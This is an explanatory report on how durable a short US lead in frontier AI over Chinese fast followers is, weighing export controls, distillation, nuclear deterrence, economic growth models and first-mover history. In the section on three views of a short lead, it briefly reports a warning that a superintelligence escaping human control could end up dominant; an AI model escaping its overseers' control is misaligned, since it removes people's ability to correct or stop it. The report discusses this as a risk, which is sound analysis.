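# Fast followers and the durability of a lead in frontier AI

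## What a lead in frontier AI is, and why nuclear weapons bear on its value

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, US companies have built these models first, and Chinese companies have produced comparable ones some months later. What does a state gain from having a model that writes software, finds security holes and does research better than any other in the world, if a rival state will have an equally good one some months later?

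The value of a lead in frontier AI depends partly on how fast know-how leaks, what the follower must build for itself, and whether being ahead helps a developer get further ahead. It also depends on nuclear weapons. Both the leading state and its rival have them, and a state that can destroy its opponent is hard to coerce, even if the opponent has better AI.

As of December 2026, three American laboratories lead frontier AI: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top places on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Google is close behind. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put its Gemini 4 Argon level with Claude Fable 5.1, the model before Anthropic's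 current one. Among the Chinese developers, *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) singles out Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, also called Z.ai. These are fast followers, developers that let another go first and then reproduce the result quickly and at lower cost. They keep costs down partly out of necessity. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Kyle Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes Chinese laboratories getting more out of each chip because American export controls and a shortage of capital leave them with fewer chips.

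He also told the committee that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as a capable person. DeepSeek and Alibaba, however, do talk about AGI. If he is right, a lead in frontier models is a lead in only one of several contests, and perhaps not the one Beijing cares about most.

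### Gap, lag and catch-up time

A lead in frontier AI can mean three things. The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower at one moment, in points on some scale. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. People often treat these as a single quantity when they say that China is some number of months behind.

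The gap and the lag can both be calculated from test scores and release dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a gap of 31 points. To find the lag, Raschka looked for the first public closed model that had scored at least 337, and found one from about three months earlier. Until someone releases a better model, the lag grows by a day every day while the gap stays at 31 points.

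Catch-up time does not appear in any such table, because it describes what would happen if the leader stopped advancing, and the leader has not stopped. Estimating it requires a model of how the follower progresses. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, provides one in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which measures ability on a scale from 0, an AI that automates the engineering of machine learning, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the worked example, the leader is at 0 and the follower is just below, at about −0.058, a gap of 0.058. The lag is six months, but if the leader stopped that day, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

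Gan's follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already learned. At the start, about 81% of its progress comes from the leader. But the amount it picks up each month is proportional to the gap, so it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research, which is why catching up takes twice as long. Compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models) changes the result a great deal. A follower that also starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. These values come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates for the United States and China.

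The same example shows that a steady lag in time can be a poor measure of how far behind a follower is. At full speed, Gan's leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and about three to cover the second, because stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors. A follower that stays exactly six months behind starts with a gap of 0.058. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is still below the halfway mark, so the gap has grown more than eightfold.

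Which measure matters depends on the decision. A general who wants to know what the other side's systems cannot yet do needs the gap. A government considering a pause at its own laboratories needs the catch-up time, since that is how long it could wait and still be ahead. Newspapers print the lag, probably because it is the easiest to compute and understand. None of the three is as reliable as a count of missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is hard to count in that way and that tests of its abilities are often very inaccurate, so two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

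### How developers make a model

Developers build a model in stages, and a follower copies each stage in a different way. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds an enormous body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its responses, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. The developer next trains it on questions paired with answers worth imitating. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass a test, and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

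A follower can learn much about pre-training from published papers, but it still has to gather the text and pay for the computing. Good examples are easier to get, because the follower can ask the leader's model questions and train on the replies, which is called distillation. Reinforcement learning needs a large stock of checkable tasks and the compute to attempt them repeatedly, and the leader's replies provide neither. Anyone who stole the finished parameters would have the product of all this work at once.

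Because training happens in stages, a follower can also gain ground between big pre-training runs. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, citing the company's launch post, that the new model differs mainly in having had far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

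### Second strike and decisive advantage

A state that leads in AI may hope to use its models to gain power over other states. Against a nuclear-armed rival, one obstacle is mutual nuclear vulnerability, a condition that dates back some seventy years. It exists when two states both have a second-strike capability, meaning that their nuclear forces can retaliate after absorbing an attack. Each state can then destroy the other no matter who strikes first, which makes a first strike suicidal. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) give this condition a central part in explaining why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

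How much of a nuclear arsenal would survive an attack matters more than its initial size. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained the details on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all the other side's weapons at nearly the same moment, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down any weapons fired back. The attacker would have almost no room for error, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

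This limits what superior strength can achieve. Winter-Levy argued that the outcome of a contest between nuclear powers depends less on who has more weapons or a bigger economy than on who cares more and will run the greater risk. He used Russia as an example. By his figure, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet Washington has limited leverage over the matters Moscow cares about most, usually territory and the survival of the regime, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war over them. On lesser matters, a stronger state still has plenty of room to apply pressure and gets its way on many of them.

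AI might overcome the limit that nuclear weapons place on the value of a lead by giving the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people could use it to take control of the world. No state can have such an advantage while mutual nuclear vulnerability holds, because at least one rival could still destroy it.

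A lead in frontier AI can be worth a good deal even if it doesn't overcome nuclear deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could project force widely and subdue opponents while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A strategic monopoly would overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at the mercy of the state that held it.

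### The assumption about retaliation

The rest of this report assumes that, whatever the leader in AI builds, the United States and China can each still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Many people dispute this assumption, and the sections below do not defend it. The report adopts it because the value of a lead is harder to assess when the lead cannot disarm a nuclear power. If a lead of a few months could do that, it would be enormously valuable and there would be little left to discuss.

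Those who expect deterrence to fail point to specific mechanisms. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, a missile defence good enough to stop the surviving weapons, and inventions nobody has thought of yet. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), worry about autonomous weapons fast enough to knock out command posts and launchers, and about AI-based intelligence that finds missiles and submarines. They add that the mere impression that an adversary could find them might undermine deterrence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raises the same concern in its commentary *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026).

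Others think the obstacles will hold. The political scientist James Fearon, as summarised by Rendall and colleagues, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Many are cheap. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani and Winter-Levy mentioned netting over roads, dummy launchers, and loudspeakers playing recordings of a submarine into the sea. An attacker also cannot rehearse a strike on every submarine at once, so a president would have to take the system's reliability largely on trust. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of "a great deal of hype" on the subject, especially among technologists.

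Confidence on this side is limited too. Lalwani allowed that a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves so quickly that rivals have no time to respond, could "really change the calculus". Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the matter by reasoning about it now, and compare people who try to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They add that even if the assumption is true, a state that wrongly fears a disarming strike may still be quick to launch its weapons in a crisis, so a lead can endanger its holder without giving it the power that the rival fears.

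### Three views of a short lead

There are three main views of what a lead of months is worth. The first is that the leader can make a short lead last, because AI that speeds up AI research will widen it. The second is that the lead erodes and is worth little, because the follower picks up what the leader has learned at a fraction of the cost. The third is that the lead gives the leader time to make powerful models safe and prepare defences before others have the same models. People who hold this third view care about whether the leader controls what it has built. Rendall and colleagues warn that if a superintelligence escapes human control, it may end up dominant instead of the state that built it.

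Much of the disagreement is about facts: how large the lag is when the right models are compared, which channels spread capability and which parts of a model's training they transfer, and whether the gap grows or closes when AI does most of the research. People who agreed on these facts could still disagree about what a government can do with a lead of a few months when its rival will be able to retaliate at the end of it.

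## The case that a short lead can be made to last

People who think the United States can make a short lead last make a six-step argument that starts from the follower's dependence on the leader.

1. Chinese developers stay close largely by drawing on American work. They train on the replies of American models, learn American methods from papers, leaks and spies, and use American chips that they smuggle in or rent abroad.
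2. The American government and the laboratories can close most of these channels.
3. China cannot soon replace the lost chips with its own.
4. AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI, so a developer with better models and more chips also improves faster.
5. With the channels closed, a lead of months therefore grows, and it becomes large before the follower has models good enough to speed up its own research as much.
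6. A large enough lead brings wealth and power that keep the follower behind.

How strong each step must be depends on the others. If nothing leaks, the lead can last with only a modest speed-up in research from AI, and an enormous speed-up would make up for a few leaks. Step 5 is the hardest to establish, because a follower that stays three months behind gets each new research tool three months after the leader does. The leader has to pull far ahead in those three months, or use its extra chips to get more out of the same tool.

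### Withholding chips

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended American controls on chip sales to China. He published it the week after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Others saw R1 as evidence against the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress in AI by forcing its engineers to be more efficient.

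Amodei replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek had come close to matching American models 7 to 10 months older for much less money, roughly as that trend predicted. Developers put such savings into larger models, so total spending keeps rising. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. He argued that smugglers can hide a trade of that size but would struggle to hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion.

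The future then depended on whether China got its millions of chips. If it did, the world would be "bipolar", and Amodei thought China might come out ahead because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If it did not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. He said it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last, but that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. He added that the aim was to keep China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should have the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

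Today's lag is about three months by Raschka's count, which is too short for a unipolar world. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed so close because the United States left gaps in its controls. The laboratories smuggle chips, rent American chips in foreign data centres, and distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If these routes are closed, the company argues, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028.

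The lead would grow because of what chips do for research. Better training methods come from experiments, and experiments need compute, so a laboratory with more chips finds more improvements. As models take over more of the research, the advantage compounds. The paper recommends three measures:

- tighter controls on chips, on remote access to them and on chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement;
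- penalties for distillation, a law that makes its illegality clear, and arrangements for American laboratories to share information about it;
- government promotion of American AI abroad, so that other countries build on American chips and models.

In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, Washington has done all this. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, and China has nothing comparable to that year's models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has done little, and Chinese models are a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, sells cheap systems to much of the world, and runs a formidable hacking force. The democracies have no security advantage from AI even though they developed it first. This scenario gives considerable support to the view that short leads are worth little, since the United States now leads by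 roughly a few months.

Anthropic has a commercial stake in the measures, because they would weaken competitors that sell cheaper Chinese models and help Anthropic sell its own abroad. Its claims may still be right, but the paper gives no calculation for the figure of 12 to 24 months, on which the whole forecast depends.

### Kokotajlo's argument from history

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead of a year or so might be decisive even if AI advanced without a sudden jump. He took as given the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people inferred from such gradual change that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate.

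Kokotajlo concluded from historical comparisons that since industrialisation, a 30-year lead has several times been enough to take over the world. He thinks the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. Fighter aircraft could shoot down aircraft 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. In the colonial period, small, technologically advanced nations conquered huge empires. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years.

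The comparisons have weaknesses. A 1939 army stranded in 1910 would soon run short of the fuel, parts and trade it depended on. And the loser could not have destroyed the winner in any of these examples.

To show how one project could get far ahead, Kokotajlo used a simple model. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them, and every project can use what the others publish. The leader therefore needs only a larger hoard than any single rival, not more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, and the hoard helps it discover more. He expected secrets to leak at about today's rate even as research sped up, because the people and institutions that keep them would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery to itself and failed, but a whole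 economy leaks more than a company does. He put the chance that a single project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

He later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, which is close to the difference between the capability gap and the calendar lag. If a leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival finds 30 a year, the lead is three years. If research speeds up tenfold and the rival finds 300 a year, the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months.

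Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves to identical cars accelerating up a ramp, the second always three seconds behind the first. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from discoveries open to everyone, a strong wind also pushes both cars, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

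He still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if a project could keep it. He also thinks that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year transition would probably reach a decisive advantage. His position now depends on how much of its progress the leader makes in private, which brings the argument back to step 2.

### Outgrowing everyone else

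A state could also dominate by becoming vastly richer than its rivals, without fighting anyone. Tom Davidson explores this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

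AGI could change this, because a country could turn output directly into more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. An economy twice as large then has twice the growth rate. If one country starts at twice the size of another, the smaller has not quite doubled by the time the larger has grown tenfold, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11.

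Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much. He then considers four objections to his own argument:

- **Trade.** Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a leader with a quarter of world output would lose to the other three quarters trading together. It needs more than half. The United States has about 25%, but Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would take its share above 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half between them.
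- **Dependence on others.** No country can make advanced chips alone, and cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third. Davidson thinks a country might accept that if growth were so fast that it recovered within weeks.
- **Diffusion.** Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. He finds this objection fairly convincing.
- **Precedent.** If 51% of the world can leave the other 49% behind, then 26% can later do the same to the remaining 25%. He expects a shared ideology, or one government in control, to prevent such splits.

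Diffusion is hard to stop partly because the leader would profit from selling its AI abroad. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI to German manufacturers, for example, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid profitable sales and accept slower growth at home. Davidson thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and he does not know whether any country would make one. The most likely version of such an effort is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian states.

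A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought this too cautious. The commenter argued that once AI systems do the research, spies will have no employees with secrets to recruit. Even a small nation could then outgrow the rest of the world, "definitely" with a head start of years and "maybe" with one of months, provided that other countries didn't attack it or cut off its trade. Davidson also sets military intervention aside.

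He adds that a country could make an economic lead permanent by expanding into space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was far ahead for a while could claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system, and keep its position even after others had copied all its technology. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

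### The RAND simulation

Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research institute RAND, turned this kind of reasoning into a model with two economies. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which the leader's gains feed further gains faster than the follower can catch up. The model follows the gaps between leader and follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in their hardware. The equation for the first gap is, in words:

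growth of the technology gap = head start + λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

The sign of λ matters most. When λ is negative, knowledge spreads and the gap tends to close; at λ = −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. When λ is positive, the gap grows faster as it widens, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The β term represents what a developer learns from deploying its systems.

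A lead can keep growing in three ways. The first is an intelligence explosion. The second is a "development flywheel", in which wide use improves the technology, which leads to wider use. The third is a hardware loop, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres that the follower cannot match. The second and third work through accumulation and do not require an intelligence explosion.

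Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. He ran the model 4,000 times across these eight combinations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 2,024 runs, and 1,942 of those included an intelligence explosion. In the other 82, the leader reached that ratio by accumulation alone, 80 times through the hardware loop and twice through the flywheel. About a fifth of all runs returned towards parity.

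According to Sytsma's summary of his report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one, though a few runs took only three years. He describes the 82 runs as "permanent economic dominance" in the summary, but in the full report he says that such an advantage need not be permanent and does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone. The think tank CNAS (2026) likewise argues that a state would still have to convert AGI into wealth, power and influence, and could fail to do so.

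He also tested two responses that the follower begins once the leader is five times richer. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's systems. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each response prevented.

| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | By accumulation alone |
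|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting early helped the follower more than acting forcefully. Against an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began early, and the odds fell quickly if it waited. Denial resembles what the United States now does to China, and a follower that depends on the leader's chips may have few ways to do the same to the leader.

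### Why ten years is a long time for a lead of months

The headline result, that about half the runs end in extreme dominance, depends heavily on the distribution of λ. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed an intelligence explosion from the outset. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 (nearly 80%) reached the 100-fold gap, compared with 82 (between 5% and 6%) of the roughly 1,500 others. The simulation helps show what follows from an intelligence explosion, but not how likely one is.

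The top of the range for λ also assumes much of what needs to be proved. Sytsma calculated it by assuming that only the leader has AI that automates AI research, and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up remains as a lasting gap after leaks and imitation. Both assumptions are reasonable to explore, but λ stays constant throughout each 20-year run, whereas a follower a few months behind would automate its own research a few months after the leader.

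Other simplifications bias the result in the same direction. In the model, AI replaces human labour perfectly, though Sytsma shows that relaxing this assumption does not rule out a decisive advantage. The model also omits third countries and alliances. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer runs would diverge, and in those that did, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size.

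A three-month head start in the model means that the leader has an outside advantage for three months, which then fades. It does not mean that the follower is three months behind. With a medium-sized advantage, the leader is about 13% ahead in technology at the end of the three months. Even at the highest value of λ, a technology gap takes about 17 months to double through its own feedback, which helps explain why a 100-fold difference in income usually takes a decade to develop.

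A leader that starts three months ahead would have to keep its secrets, its chip controls and its allies' cooperation for ten years, 40 times the length of its initial lead. It would have to do this through several elections, while the follower watched the gap widen and looked for ways to stop it. The lead of one to two years that Anthropic hopes for would be a better start, but it too would have to hold for many years beyond 2028 to produce anything like Sytsma's result.

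A lag of months could produce an enormous economic gap if growth became fast enough. Davidson guesses that physical capital would double in about a year after AGI. If output grew at that rate, a follower six months behind on the same path would have about 70% of the leader's output. For the leader to be 100 times richer, output would have to double about every four weeks, or every two weeks if the lag were three months. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but the leader would have to keep its lead through the slower years before then.

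## The case that followers catch up and a short lead buys little

Economic history offers reasons to doubt that a leader could hold off its rivals for a decade. Copying a product usually costs less than inventing it, competitors learn technical details quickly, and companies that opened new markets have often lost them. Those who think a short lead gives little advantage add that countries grow rich and powerful by using a technology widely, which takes much longer than a few months. If they are right, the leader in frontier AI pays most of the cost of discovery and gets only a brief head start, which it cannot use to disarm a rival whose nuclear forces would survive an attack.

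### The economics of coming second

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that countries that industrialised late often did so at a different speed and in a different way from those before them. He therefore thought Karl Marx was only half right that the industrially advanced country shows the less developed one a picture of its future. According to Fishlow's (2003) summary of the theory, *Alexander Gerschenkron*, late developers could borrow advanced technology, and they built institutions to replace what they lacked. England relied on markets, Germany created large banks to supply capital, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state played a larger role. Successful latecomers then grew faster than the countries they were following.

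Similarly, the follower in Gan's model learns fastest when it is furthest behind. Chinese AI only partly fits Gerschenkron's theory. The state invests heavily in chipmaking, but DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. Fishlow also notes that Gerschenkron based his theory mainly on successes, although many late developers failed. A country that is behind has plenty to borrow, but it still needs engineers, capital and machines to use it.

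In a 1981 study that Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured how much money and time followers save, using data on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the innovating company estimated the cost and time of imitation. The costs included everything from applied research to starting up production and marketing. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long, but for about half the products the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. Patents offered limited protection, since rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

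With ratios like these, a follower can stay close without catching up. Suppose the leader launches a new generation every 12 months, and the follower waits for each launch and copies it in 8.4 months. The follower stays 8.4 months behind indefinitely and spends about two-thirds as much. To do better, it has to start before the launch or invent something itself.

Followers can often start early because companies are bad at keeping secrets. In a 1985 study, Mansfield gathered data from 100 American firms on how quickly information leaked. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

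The lag in AI is now about three months, so Chinese developers must be developing similar models in parallel, helped by whatever they learn about the leader's results. If they waited a year for the details to leak before starting work, the lag would be longer. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later using a method of its own. Perhaps the most valuable thing DeepSeek learned from o1 was that the approach worked.

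Mansfield also reports that countries with high research spending tend to start making a new product quickly even when someone else invented it. Their own research helps them understand and improve on what rivals do. This applies to China, whose laboratories do much original work.

AI also differs from Mansfield's products in a way that makes following harder. A drug stays the same while imitators work on it, but the leading laboratories replace their models every few months, so a copy of an old model soon loses much of its value. Even among the products in the 1981 study, about one-seventh cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that no patent disclosed.

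Followers probably find it harder to catch up in advanced chips than in AI models. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes a similar case in aircraft engines, where Chinese companies still lagged despite state support because research was costly and the learning curve steep. An AI developer that can copy a training method may therefore still lack the chips to run it at full scale.

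### How often pioneers keep their markets

Earlier research had suggested that the first company in a market usually keeps a large share of it. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis suspected that the data overstated pioneers' success. The main databases left out companies that had failed and let the survivors classify themselves, and in one of them 52% of businesses claimed to be pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead searched old articles and books to find the first company to sell in each of 36 product categories, from cameras to camcorders.

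The study found that 47% of the 36 pioneers had failed, meaning the original brand had stopped selling in that category. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting failures as zero, and only four still led. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. Among companies that led during a market's early growth, only 8% had failed, the average share was 28%, and more than half still led. These companies had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

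The results depend on how one defines the market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines because 3M sold its Thermofax copier nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery object in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying. The same problem arises in AI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a mass-market chatbot.

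Lieberman and Montgomery's review of the research is also more favorable to pioneers. On average, pioneers have larger market shares than later entrants, and in one large dataset they earned higher profits for 12 to 14 years before followers overtook them. But in a study of 46 major innovations, the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

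According to Lieberman and Montgomery, a pioneer's advantage can last only under certain conditions:

- it can keep its technology to itself;
- it can acquire scarce resources before others do;
- its customers would find switching costly;
- its product becomes more useful as more people use it.

Chips give the leading AI laboratories an advantage of the second kind. The other conditions look weaker. Methods leak, and a programmer can often replace one model with another in an afternoon, although a company that has built a model deep into its software will find this harder. Lieberman and Montgomery add that later entrants can easily leapfrog a pioneer when products improve fast and customers largely agree on what counts as better. Both are true of AI. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* similarly reports that, across product categories, pioneers did worse where quality mattered more to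 buyers and where later entrants gained more from newer technology.

This evidence is about companies, and a country can keep its lead while its companies lose theirs. In Golder and Tellis's data, leadership in fax machines and video games passed from American companies to Japanese ones. More often it passed between American companies, as in personal computers, where IBM overtook the small firm MITS. If Anthropic displaced OpenAI, or Google displaced both, the United States would still be ahead. The history of pioneers should therefore worry an investor in one laboratory more than it worries the US government.

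### Abiri and the durable lead assumption

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) applies the case for fast catch-up to AI policy. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that governments should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He thinks this belief assumes that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation substantially slows developers, and that reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than hasty development takes away.

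The first of these is the durable lead assumption. Its defenders expect rivals to struggle with the cost of data centres, export controls on chips, and customers' existing dependence on software with the leader's models built in. Abiri replies that Chinese developers have been closing the gap despite American advantages in money and compute.

Training costs fall quickly. By his figures, training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, and $450,000 in 2022. Knowledge also spreads through open releases, security breaches and researchers who change jobs. Chip controls led Chinese companies to stockpile, work around the controls through cloud computing, and get more from the hardware they had. He cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation among those affected.

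His main evidence comes from Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index*. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a mathematics test.

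In December 2026 Chinese models are still behind, although extending these lines would have put them level during 2025 and ahead after that. On the index that Raschka used, the best Chinese open-weight model scores about 8% below the best American model. This figure and Abiri's 1.7% come from different scales, so they do not show whether the gap has grown, but the rapid convergence of 2024 did not continue to parity. Part of that convergence came from the tests, because by the end of 2024 the best models were close to the maximum score on MMLU and the leader had almost no room to pull away.

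Abiri reports that DeepSeek spent $6 million on training to match o1, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, and acknowledges that the full cost of development was probably much higher. The $6 million covers only the final training run of the base model for R1, and excludes earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases. Falling costs also help the leader, which, as Amodei argued, spends the savings on larger models. A study of chip companies' research is weak evidence of whether a Chinese AI laboratory has enough chips.

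Today's lag does support his claim that AI leads last months. His policy argument depends on little else, because it weighs a temporary gain in speed against the lasting risks of weaker oversight. He accepts that giving up regulation might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. He would therefore have to reconsider if the leader could use a lead of months to secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence, two of the benefits he names.

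### Ding on how great powers rise

A country could also build the best models for years and still gain less from AI than a rival that used slightly worse ones throughout its economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding provides the theory for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), where he argues against the "leading sector" view that countries rise by dominating the most important new industries before anyone else. Ding thinks that long-run growth comes from the broad adoption of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve work in many industries at once (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). He calls this process diffusion, but "adoption" is clearer here because a technology can spread to a rival country without spreading through its economy.

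Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) describes how Ding draws on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the foremost economic power. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where companies in many industries made better use of computers.

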